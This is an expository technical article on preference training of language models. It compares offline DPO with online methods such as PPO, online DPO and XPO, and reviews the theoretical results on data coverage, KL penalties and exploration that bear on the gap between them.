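# Online and offline preference training of language models: the theory, and why developers changed their methods

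## How models are trained on preferences, and what online and offline mean

In pretraining, a large language model learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). It can then continue almost any passage, but it will not reliably answer a question, because a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. Developers therefore fine-tune the model (train it further), usually first on demonstrations, which are examples of good answers, and then on preferences, which are judgements that one answer is better than another. These judgements come from both people and AI systems.

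Preference training can run offline, on answers and judgements collected beforehand, or online, on answers that the model generates during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known offline method, appeared in 2023 and is much simpler to run than the reinforcement learning that preceded it. Later proofs and experiments showed that DPO performs worse than methods that keep sampling from the current model. Developers' published methods changed over the same years, but it is not clear that the research was the reason.

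### Demonstrations, comparisons and a reward model

The standard recipe is the one Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, collected example responses to some 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The result is a first policy. A policy is a language model treated as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$.

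The contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any response a single score. Finally, they trained the policy to score well on the reward model, using 31,000 prompts without human labels. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

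Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which each response has a hidden reward $r$ and the chance that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

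A gap of 0 means that people pick each response half the time. A gap of 1 means that they pick the better response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. This model of people's choices allows for noise, which matters because the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. However, it can't represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

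### The shared objective and PPO

A policy that chased the reward model's score and nothing else would soon find responses that score well and read badly. RLHF therefore maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

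The KL divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses that the policy itself generates, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

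Text consists of discrete tokens, so developers cannot simply differentiate this objective through the process of generating a response. Instead, they usually use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. At each step, PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, subtracts the drift penalty, and makes the better-than-expected responses more likely. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the policy. PPO also trains another network, the critic, to estimate the expected score. A run can therefore involve four large networks (policy, reference, reward model and critic) and constant sampling, and it is sensitive to its settings.

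### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Their derivation is short. For any fixed reward, a little algebra turns the objective into a KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, plus a term that $\pi$ cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is exactly that distribution:

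$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

This is the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If one response's reward exceeds another's by $\beta$, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 2.7. The catch is $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, and that is far too many to compute. It turns out not to matter. Let $h_\pi(y)$ stand for the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under a policy $\pi$ and its probability under the reference policy, the same quantity that the KL divergence averages. Taking logarithms of the formula above and solving for the reward gives

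$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(h_{\pi^*}(y) + \log Z(x)\big)$$

and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The troublesome term is identical for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is a probability that people prefer $y_w$, written entirely in terms of the policy. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, and maximizing the likelihood of the recorded labels yields the DPO loss for a pair:

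$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) - h_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

This is an ordinary classification loss. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so the expression in brackets is zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update then pushes the preferred response up relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. The loss depends only on the margin between the two responses. Lambert explains in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, that the probabilities of both often fall during training, with the rejected one falling faster.

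DPO and RLHF start from the same pairs and the same Bradley-Terry assumption. The derivation of DPO shows that the two methods share an optimum, but not that they produce the same policy from a finite set of pairs. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective" as RLHF. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes the equivalence of the two methods as the position of the early literature and argues against it. The drift penalty in the objective is an average over the policy's own responses, so measuring it requires samples from the policy, and DPO never draws any. DPO adjusts probabilities only at the recorded responses and leaves the rest to generalization, so its results depend heavily on coverage, meaning how well the recorded responses include those a good policy would give. According to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement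 Learning for LLMs* (2025), no theoretical guarantee links a lower DPO loss to a higher expected reward. But because DPO never samples from the policy, it can use pairs from any source, including another model's responses, and this is a large part of its practical appeal.

### What "online" can mean

Writers use "online" for three different facts about a training run: who wrote the responses, when they were sampled, and whether anyone collected new labels for them. As a result, the same procedure can get opposite names. Song and colleagues call PPO with a reward model fitted once to old comparisons online, because the policy keeps generating responses. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) call it "offline PPO", because the reward function stays fixed, and they reserve "online" for training that brings in new feedback.

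Xiong and colleagues' usage matches the older one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, used "online data collection" to mean that people kept labelling new samples throughout a PPO run of two million episodes, while the researchers retrained the reward model on the new labels. Three quarters of the additional labels were due by the halfway point, and the run paused whenever the labellers fell behind. The paper called the same PPO run without additional labels the "offline case".

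The meaning of "on-policy" also varies. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, use it only when both responses in a pair come from the current policy at that training step. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, treat on-policy training as a special case of online training, which may also use samples from somewhat earlier versions of the model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, use "online" and "on-policy" as synonyms. Lambert describes the practice of calling a fixed dataset "on-policy" when some of its responses come from the model that will train on it. Under that usage, a run can be both on-policy and offline.

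Describing what happens in a training run is safer than just calling it "online" or "offline." Four cases cover most of what researchers have compared.

| Training run | Who wrote the responses | When | New labels during training | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on another model's responses | Another model | Before training | None | Offline, off-policy |
| DPO on one batch of the model's own responses | The model before preference training | Before training | None | Offline, on-policy only at the start |
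| DPO in rounds | The latest version of the model | Before each round | Yes, from people, an AI judge or a reward model | Iterative |
| PPO with a reward model fitted once | The current policy | At every step | No new comparisons, only scores from the old reward model | Online, on-policy |

When the pairs come from another model, DPO trains the policy on text that it would seldom write. Guo and colleagues checked this by comparing summaries sampled from GPT-2 Large with summaries sampled from a different model, PaLM 2 S. GPT-2 Large assigned clearly lower probabilities to the PaLM 2 S summaries than to its own.

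Training on a batch of the model's own responses removes that initial mismatch. By default, Rafailov and colleagues sample both responses from the reference policy before labelling them. They also expect people to reuse public datasets. When the model that produced a dataset is unavailable, they suggest first fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so that the reference policy resembles the data more closely. Guo and colleagues object that neither measure lasts, because the policy starts to change with the first update while the batch stays fixed, and the distance between them grows as training continues.

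Training in rounds keeps that distance small. Developers sample new pairs from the latest policy, obtain labels, run DPO on them, and repeat. Xu and colleagues treat the number of labelling phases, $F$, as adjustable. With $F = 1$, the training is offline. When $F$ equals the number of training steps, every update uses fresh pairs, and the method is online DPO. Having people label pairs at every step would be impractical, so online DPO relies on automatic judges. Guo and colleagues sample two responses at each step and use a language model to choose between them. The version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a recent textbook, samples several responses, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest.

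PPO with an old reward model trains on responses from the current policy, but the reward model that scores them is not updated. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, stress that such a reward model was trained only on the pairs that an offline method would use directly. If PPO still performs better, the advantage cannot come from additional human information. The reward model may also make more errors as training proceeds, because the policy's responses become less like the ones the reward model was trained to score. Real systems do not always fit neatly into one of the four cases. Ouyang and colleagues noted that they could repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons on the current best policy, but most of their comparisons came from the supervised models, with some from policies already trained by PPO.

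Two later terms, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and verifiable rewards, belong on the online side. GRPO scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the algorithms that don't use PPO's critic. Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check, such as whether an answer matches or a test passes, instead of a preference model. The check stays valid when the policy changes, so new labels are mostly unnecessary.

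### Did the research change what developers do?

Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF that when DPO appeared, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most supposedly aligned models had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. By his account, it took until about autumn 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work, and the model Zephyr-β then set off a wave of adoption. Critical papers soon followed from Guo and colleagues in February 2024, Tang and colleagues in May, and Song and colleagues in June.

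If those papers led developers to change their methods, the changes should come after the papers, and technical reports should cite them or give the same reasons. Developers may equally have reached the same conclusions on their own. The 2019 experiments had already shown that fresh human labels mattered for summarization, though not for simpler style tasks, and OpenAI was sampling from the current policy in 2022, before DPO existed. A laboratory with that experience did not need a theorem in 2024 to reach those conclusions. Researchers may also have explained effects that practitioners had already noticed, while practitioners adopted methods that researchers had tested. The two groups overlap, since Tang and all his co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, which trains its own language models.

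## Proofs that offline DPO needs broader data than online training

DPO trains only on recorded responses, so its effect on other responses depends on how the model generalizes. In a 2024 NeurIPS paper, Song and colleagues proved that DPO can fail badly when the reference policy never gives some responses, while RLHF with a reward model fitted to the same preference pairs keeps a performance guarantee. The result relies heavily on some of its assumptions, so how much it explains about real language models depends on how well those assumptions fit them.

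### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues assume that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, that people choose between them according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that true rewards are bounded. They measure coverage with the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. If the ratio is 100, the policy gives that response 100 times as often as the reference does, so an error in its estimated reward has 100 times as much weight under the policy as it had in the training data.

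Global coverage means that a single constant limits this ratio for every policy, prompt and response:

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

Global coverage must hold even for a policy that always answers prompt $x$ with the same response $y$, and for that policy the ratio is $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The reference policy must therefore give every possible response, including nonsense, with probability at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$.

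Local coverage applies the same limit only to policies whose average KL divergence from the reference is at most $\varepsilon$. Its constant, $C_{\varepsilon}$, can't exceed $C_{\text{glo}}$ because the limit has to hold for fewer policies.

### The three results

Let $J$ be the shared objective with the true reward in it, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximizes it. Song and colleagues prove the following:

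- If global coverage fails, a policy can meet their condition for successful DPO training and still have $J = -\infty$.
- If global coverage holds, DPO falls short of $J(\pi^*)$ by at most a constant times $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}}$.
- If the reward model's outputs have a limit, RLHF falls short by at most a constant times $C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}}$, which needs only local coverage.

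The two quantities under the square roots are squared errors in the reward, averaged over the reference policy's responses. For RLHF, this is the error of the reward model. For DPO, it is the error of the implicit reward, the reward function for which the trained policy would be optimal.

Both upper bounds come from the same argument. Each method produces a policy $\hat\pi$ that is optimal for its own estimated reward $\hat r$. Its shortfall on the true objective can therefore be no larger than the disagreement between $\hat r$ and the true reward $r^*$ on two responses, one from the best policy and one from the trained policy:

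$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi^*,\; y_2 \sim \hat\pi}\big[(r^* - \hat r)(y_1) - (r^* - \hat r)(y_2)\big]$$

Training keeps this disagreement small only for responses from the reference policy. Switching to responses from $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ can multiply the mean squared error by up to $C^2$, one factor of the coverage constant $C$ for each response, and taking the square root leaves $C$.

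RLHF gets the smaller constant because its policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is limited, while DPO has no equivalent limit. Suppose that the reward model's outputs lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The reference policy has zero KL divergence from itself, and no other policy can improve on its average score by more than $2R'$. A policy that maximizes score minus $\beta$ times KL divergence therefore has a KL divergence of at most $2R'/\beta$. With $R' = 5$ and $\beta = 1$, the limit is 10.

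### A counterexample with three responses

The negative result builds on an example by Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. Their reference policy gives each of two responses half the time and never gives a third. The dataset has one pair, in which the first response beats the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second response has probability zero. A policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the unseen third response 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss, whereas PPO would always give the first response.

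Song and colleagues object that this example requires people to prefer the first response every time, which implies an infinite reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model. The example also allows the implicit reward to be wrong by any amount. Their version keeps the three responses but makes the reward gap finite and limits the error in the implicit reward.

Take $\beta = 1$, and suppose that people prefer the first response to the second 75% of the time. True rewards of 0.41 and −0.69 produce that preference, and the best policy gives the two responses 75% and 25% of the time. Now suppose that DPO's implicit reward is too low by 0.2 on both. Each probability shrinks by a factor of $e^{-0.2}$, about 0.82, and the probability that this frees has to go somewhere:

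| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Best policy | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A policy that DPO permits | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The trained policy now gives the third response 18% of the time, although the reference policy never does. The ratio of the two probabilities is infinite, so the KL divergence is infinite and $J$ is $-\infty$. Yet the implicit reward's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is only 0.04.

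This error doesn't change the DPO loss, because the first response is still three times as likely as the second, as it is under the best policy. A policy with probabilities of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96 would have the same loss. Song and colleagues favored DPO by assuming that its implicit reward is roughly right in absolute terms, since the loss constrains only differences between rewards.

The same error would not harm RLHF, which reweights the reference probabilities and then rescales them. An error of 0.2 on both responses therefore cancels out, and a response with a reference probability of zero keeps a probability of zero.

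The infinite loss comes entirely from the KL penalty, because true rewards are bounded. A user would suffer only if the third response were bad. The proof shows that such a policy is compatible with successful training by this measure, but it does not show that training from the reference policy would reach it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse only the methods' statistics, not their optimization. They prove a similar result for identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss, and conjecture that other offline methods of this type have the same problem.

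### What happens when no response has zero probability

A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so every complete response has a nonzero probability. $C_{\text{glo}}$ is therefore finite, and the impossibility result does not strictly apply. The upper bound still applies but is of little use. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. $C_{\text{glo}}$ must then be at least $10^{30}$, and no realistic reward error is small enough to compensate for a factor that large.

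If the reference policy in the example instead gives the third response one time in a million, the methods differ only in degree. If DPO still raises that probability to 18%, the KL divergence is about 2.1 rather than infinite, compared with 0.13 for the best policy. The implicit reward of the third response is then about 12. An error of that size barely affects the average over the reference policy's responses, because the third response is so rare that most datasets of 100,000 pairs would not contain it.

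If the reward model never scores above 5, a model trained with RLHF would give the third response less than 0.02% of the time. But if the reward model mistakenly scored that response 13, the trained model would give it about 35% of the time. Sampling alone would not prevent this failure without the limit on reward scores. Song and colleagues note that RLHF also fails in their counterexample if the learned reward can grow without limit. They consider a limit realistic because developers routinely clip or normalize reward scores, whereas DPO's implicit reward is the logarithm of a probability ratio and has no natural ceiling.

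That is a fair reason to treat the two methods differently, but a reward limit helps only if it is small compared with $\beta$. Song and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 in their experiments. At that value, a reward limit of 5 guarantees only that the KL divergence stays below 200, while the DPO models they trained reached at most about 69.

A small KL divergence also doesn't ensure a small coverage constant. In the modified example, policies within a KL divergence of 10 can give the third response about 760,000 times as often as the reference does, so the local constant is not much smaller than the global one, which is a million. Song and colleagues note that the ratio can grow exponentially with the KL divergence, so they have to assume that the local constant is reasonably small.

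Small experiments show the milder failure that this analysis would predict. Xu, Fu and colleagues trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses, where the preference data covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO's explicit KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

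However, generalization can help DPO. The probability ratio doesn't account for similarities between responses, but a neural network that learns about one response also learns about similar ones. Song and colleagues built a problem with 100 responses described by 16 shared features and drew preference pairs only from the first 50. Both DPO and an online method raised the probability of the best response, even though it was not in the data. When the researchers removed the shared features, DPO moved probability to unseen responses whether or not they were good. A dataset can therefore be broad enough for a model that generalizes well, even if it leaves out most of the responses a good policy would give.

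### Online training without new labels

The online method in these proofs is RLHF with a reward model fitted once, so it collects no new comparisons during training. Its advantage comes from applying the drift penalty to the current policy's outputs.

In the three-response example, RLHF stays away from the uncovered response. Raheja and Pochhi's later summary instead attributes the separation to exploration, with online methods finding high-reward responses that the dataset did not cover. Song and colleagues also assume more than coverage of the best policy, which they conjecture would not be enough for RLHF because a KL penalty is too weak. Raheja and Pochhi define partial coverage as coverage of the best policy alone. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a separate benefit of fresh labels.

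### An offline method with weaker requirements

DPO and similar losses need broad data, but not all offline methods do. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves this with χPO, which changes one line of DPO. DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio between the trained and reference probabilities, and χPO adds the ratio itself to that logarithm. If a policy gives a response 1,000 times as often as the reference does, DPO's term is 6.9 and χPO's is about 1,007. A response therefore needs a far larger implicit reward under χPO to justify the same increase in probability. The change amounts to adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy concentrates on responses that are rare under the reference.

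Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses, all of which the reference policy sometimes gives. With a dataset of 1,000 pairs, the reference policy in their example gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time, and each of two rare responses 0.05% of the time. One rare response is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. A fourth response, also worth 0, takes up the rest. About 13% of the time, neither rare response appears in the data. The pairs then contain no information about which of them is good, and the fitted reward may favour the wrong one. If it does and $\beta$ is 0.05, DPO gives the worthless rare response about 96% of the time. χPO gives it at most about 2% of the time and mostly keeps to the decent response. A larger $\beta$ would make DPO safer here, but would hold it too close to the reference policy to improve much. With a more elaborate construction,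 Huang and colleagues prove that DPO can fail at every value of $\beta$.

The example counts against RLHF as well, because an exact RLHF run with the same mistaken reward would produce the same policy as DPO. Both would reweight the same reference probabilities by the same rewards. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak for both PPO and DPO, which is consistent with Song and colleagues' caution about the size of their local constant. Together, the two papers suggest that the type of penalty can matter as much as whether training is online.

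χPO's own guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy with which it competes. In return, it promises to match the best policy that the data cover well, and nothing beyond that. The best setting of $\beta$ also depends on quantities that a developer would not know.

### HyPO, a test of the explanation

If DPO is weak because it never measures drift on the policy's own responses, adding that measurement should help. Song and colleagues did this in hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). At each step, HyPO computes the ordinary DPO loss on recorded pairs, then samples responses from the current policy to estimate and penalize the KL divergence. It needs no new labels, reward model or critic. In theory, an idealized version that strictly limits the KL divergence has the same type of guarantee as RLHF.

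They tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia language models and having GPT-4 judge whether each model's summary was better than one written by a person. Averaged over three runs, DPO won 44.4% of these comparisons and HyPO won 50.5% at 2.8 billion parameters, with KL divergences of 69 and 49; at 1.4 billion parameters, DPO won 42.2% and HyPO won 46.4%, with KL divergences of 45 and 27. HyPO also drifted less than DPO when training continued for five passes through the data.

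The results for general chat are harder to interpret because HyPO also penalized long responses in this experiment, so its advantage over DPO may not come only from the KL term. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. Because HyPO samples responses during training, one pass through the chat data took 18 hours, compared with three for DPO.

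HyPO did not catch up with PPO. Song and colleagues refer to Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) for PPO's results on the same summarization task. *REBEL*, the 2024 paper, reports that at 2.8 billion parameters PPO won 67.4% of comparisons and DPO 53.7%. That DPO result is higher than HyPO's 50.5%, so the win rates in the two papers are not directly comparable. A better but still rough comparison is each method's gain over DPO in its own paper, which was nearly 14 points for PPO and about six for HyPO.

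For the smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, Gao and colleagues measured almost the same KL divergence for DPO and PPO (29.6 and 29.3), but PPO won 51.7% of comparisons and DPO only 42.7%. The amount of drift therefore doesn't account for the difference. This doesn't refute the coverage argument, because two policies can drift equally far in different directions. Song and colleagues concede that their theory may not explain every benefit of online RLHF, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better.

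### Gaps that coverage does not explain

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), three of whom had also worked on the coverage proofs, argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that DPO's weak control of drift contributes to the gap between offline and online training but cannot explain all of it. They point out that DPO with an added KL penalty still trails full online methods, and that SimPO, an offline method with no reference policy, performs well on several benchmarks. Online methods also do better on some tasks where staying close to the reference has little value. In their own experiments, online training did better than offline training even with the same loss and the same type of penalty. The experiments of Tang and colleagues also count against coverage as the main explanation.

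Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under idealized conditions, online and offline training have the same optimal solutions "regardless of the coverage". This is compatible with the earlier proofs because the assumptions differ. Swamy and colleagues assume that the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy does implicitly. Song and colleagues place a limit on the reward model that the policy's implicit reward lacks, and the gap they prove between online and offline training depends on that difference.

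RLHF can need less data than DPO even when the data has good coverage. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) confirm that the two methods reach the same optimum with unlimited data if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the best policy. They then construct a limited-data problem where the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model can make use of this sparsity, so its error shrinks in proportion to $k \log d / n$ for $n$ samples. DPO's loss obscures the sparsity, and its error shrinks no faster than $d/n$. With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, and ignoring constant factors, DPO would need roughly 100 times as many samples. But Shi and colleagues also show that if the policy can represent the best policy and the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward, DPO still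 finds the best policy with unlimited data, while RLHF may not.

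## Proofs that fresh comparisons speed up learning

The online method in Song and colleagues' proofs samples new responses but collects no preference labels for them. Such labels add information that the original dataset lacks, and several papers prove that a learner that gets them can reach a good policy with far fewer comparisons. The gain depends on how often the starting model already writes good responses. If it almost never does, sampling from the current policy may not find any.

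### A main policy and an exploring policy

Xiong and colleagues posted the first version of their theory in December 2023, two months before Guo and colleagues' paper on online DPO. They based its setting on what developers were already doing. Anthropic and Meta were collecting new comparisons from their latest models about once a week, and for Llama 2, Meta combined 1.5 million existing comparisons with 1.4 million new ones. The technical report for Yi-Lightning, a 2024 model from the Chinese company 01.AI, later cited Xiong and colleagues' paper.

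The theory still uses the Bradley-Terry assumption and the shared objective, and also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and response. Learning people's preferences then means estimating these $d$ weights. A comparison is informative if the two responses differ in features whose weights are still uncertain.

In each round of training, the algorithm fits a reward to all the comparisons so far and computes the policy that maximizes that reward minus the usual KL penalty. This main policy generates one response to each prompt. A second policy, the "enhancer", generates the other, solely to make the comparison informative. The algorithm chooses the enhancer to differ as much as possible from the main policy in the uncertain features, but limits its KL divergence from the main policy according to how much uncertainty the comparison could resolve.

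With $d$ weights to learn, comparisons can be highly informative only about $d$ times, up to a logarithmic factor. Uncertainty must therefore be low in some round, even for the enhancer's responses, and the main policy in that round is close to the best one. Getting within $\epsilon$ of the best policy on the shared objective takes about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, again up to a logarithmic factor. With 10 weights and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this comes to about 36 rounds of 1,000 comparisons, ignoring constants.

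This guarantee doesn't require any existing data. If a developer already has comparisons with good coverage, the second response can come from the reference policy, but the guarantee then depends on that coverage.

Nobody has an exact formula for the uncertainty of a large neural network, so Xiong and colleagues suggest substitutes for the enhancer, such as a checkpoint from a different point in training, a different sampling temperature, or the best of several samples according to a reward model. These make the two responses differ, but the proof doesn't cover them.

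### Why plain sampling can miss good responses

Online DPO usually has no enhancer and samples both responses from the current policy. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) call this passive exploration and prove that it can fail.

Suppose that a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference policy generates the better one with probability one in a million. If the better response's reward is higher by 1 and $\beta$ is 0.05, the best policy multiplies its odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and generates it 99.8% of the time. But a pair that contains the same response twice provides no training signal for DPO, because the loss is then $\log 2$ for every policy. It takes about 500,000 comparisons on average to get the first pair with two different responses. Until then the policy doesn't change, so sampling from the current policy is the same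 as sampling from the reference.

Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons online DPO needs can grow exponentially with $1/\beta$. Under their bound, online DPO can keep failing for $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ comparisons, which is only about 6 when $\beta$ is 0.05 but about 134,000 when $\beta$ is 0.01. The same problem affects offline DPO, DPO in rounds and PPO, so it is separate from the gap between offline and online training, and on-policy sampling alone does not solve it.

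Their remedy, exploratory preference optimization (XPO), changes online DPO in two ways. It takes one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, and it adds a term to the DPO loss:

$$\alpha \sum_{i} \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\tilde y_i$ are the responses sampled from the reference policy so far, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. Minimizing the loss now lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy typically gives. Since probabilities add up to one, other responses become more likely.

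In the example, this raises the probability of the rare response until the current policy samples it. The labeller then compares it with the common response, and the ordinary DPO loss trains the policy on the result. If the rare response had been worse, this training would have lowered its probability again. Reinforcement learning theorists use the name "optimism in the face of uncertainty" for this principle of treating untested options as good until results show otherwise.

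The number of comparisons XPO needs is proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon^2$, where $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures coverage under the best possible data distribution rather than under the reference policy. In the example, a dataset split evenly between the two responses would have a coverage constant of at most 2, compared with a million for the reference policy. For real text, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is small only if the candidate policies are similar enough for one dataset to cover them all. The guarantee assumes that training finds the minimum of the new loss, which Xie and colleagues expect to become harder as $\beta$ shrinks.

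The experiment by Xie and colleagues doesn't settle whether XPO's added term helps in practice. After three rounds of training, a Llama 3 8B model had a length-controlled win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with XPO, against 27.3% with the same procedure without the term. Xie and colleagues warn that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between runs with different random seeds.

### When an exploration term is worth having

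*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner does not need an exploration term. The algorithm fits a reward to all the comparisons so far, samples one response from the best policy for that reward and one from the reference policy, and repeats. Its total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only with $\log T$.

This works because of the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy can't give any response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as often as the reference, so the reference must already give every useful response sometimes. But the bound is also multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, the value in Wu and colleagues' simulations, and about 485 million when $\beta$ is 0.05. Kim and colleagues note that standard implementations set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. Wu and colleagues' result is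 consistent with Xie and colleagues'. Plain sampling is enough when the penalty is strong but may be far too slow when it is weak.

Using the reference policy for the second response has its own drawback. XPO's bound on the shortfall contains a factor of $e^{2R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards. For a range of 5, the factor is about 22,000. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. Suppose that two new responses beat the reference response by 5 and 6 points of reward. People would prefer them to the reference response 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and detecting that difference would take a great many labels. If people compared the two new responses directly, they would choose the better one 73% of the time.

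Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, keeps the source of the second response fixed for a while and then replaces it with the latest policy, so the two responses stay closely matched. Its exploration term favors a high estimated chance of winning the comparison instead of a high estimated reward. With both changes, the number of comparisons needed grows polynomially with the reward range instead of exponentially.

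### How each batch improves the next

Many developers use online DPO without any exploration term and still get better results than with offline DPO. Kim and colleagues' January 2026 proof explains how this can happen when the starting model is good enough for DPO to work at all.

They consider linear softmax policies, which reweight the reference probabilities according to $d$ fixed features $\phi$:

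$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\theta^\top \phi(x,y)\big)$$

A policy is then a list of $d$ numbers, $\theta$, and the best policy is $\theta^*$. The error $\delta$ is the distance between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$, and the KL divergence between the two policies is at most $\delta^2$.

Coverage here concerns features instead of whole responses. A coverage constant of 1,000 means that, for some combination of features, the variance among the sampled responses can be as little as a thousandth of the variance among the best policy's responses. It is hard to learn a feature's weight from comparisons between responses that hardly differ in that feature. Let $C(r)$ be the largest coverage constant of any policy within distance $r$ of the best one. It can't exceed $e^{2r}$, so it falls quickly towards 1 as the policy approaches the best one.

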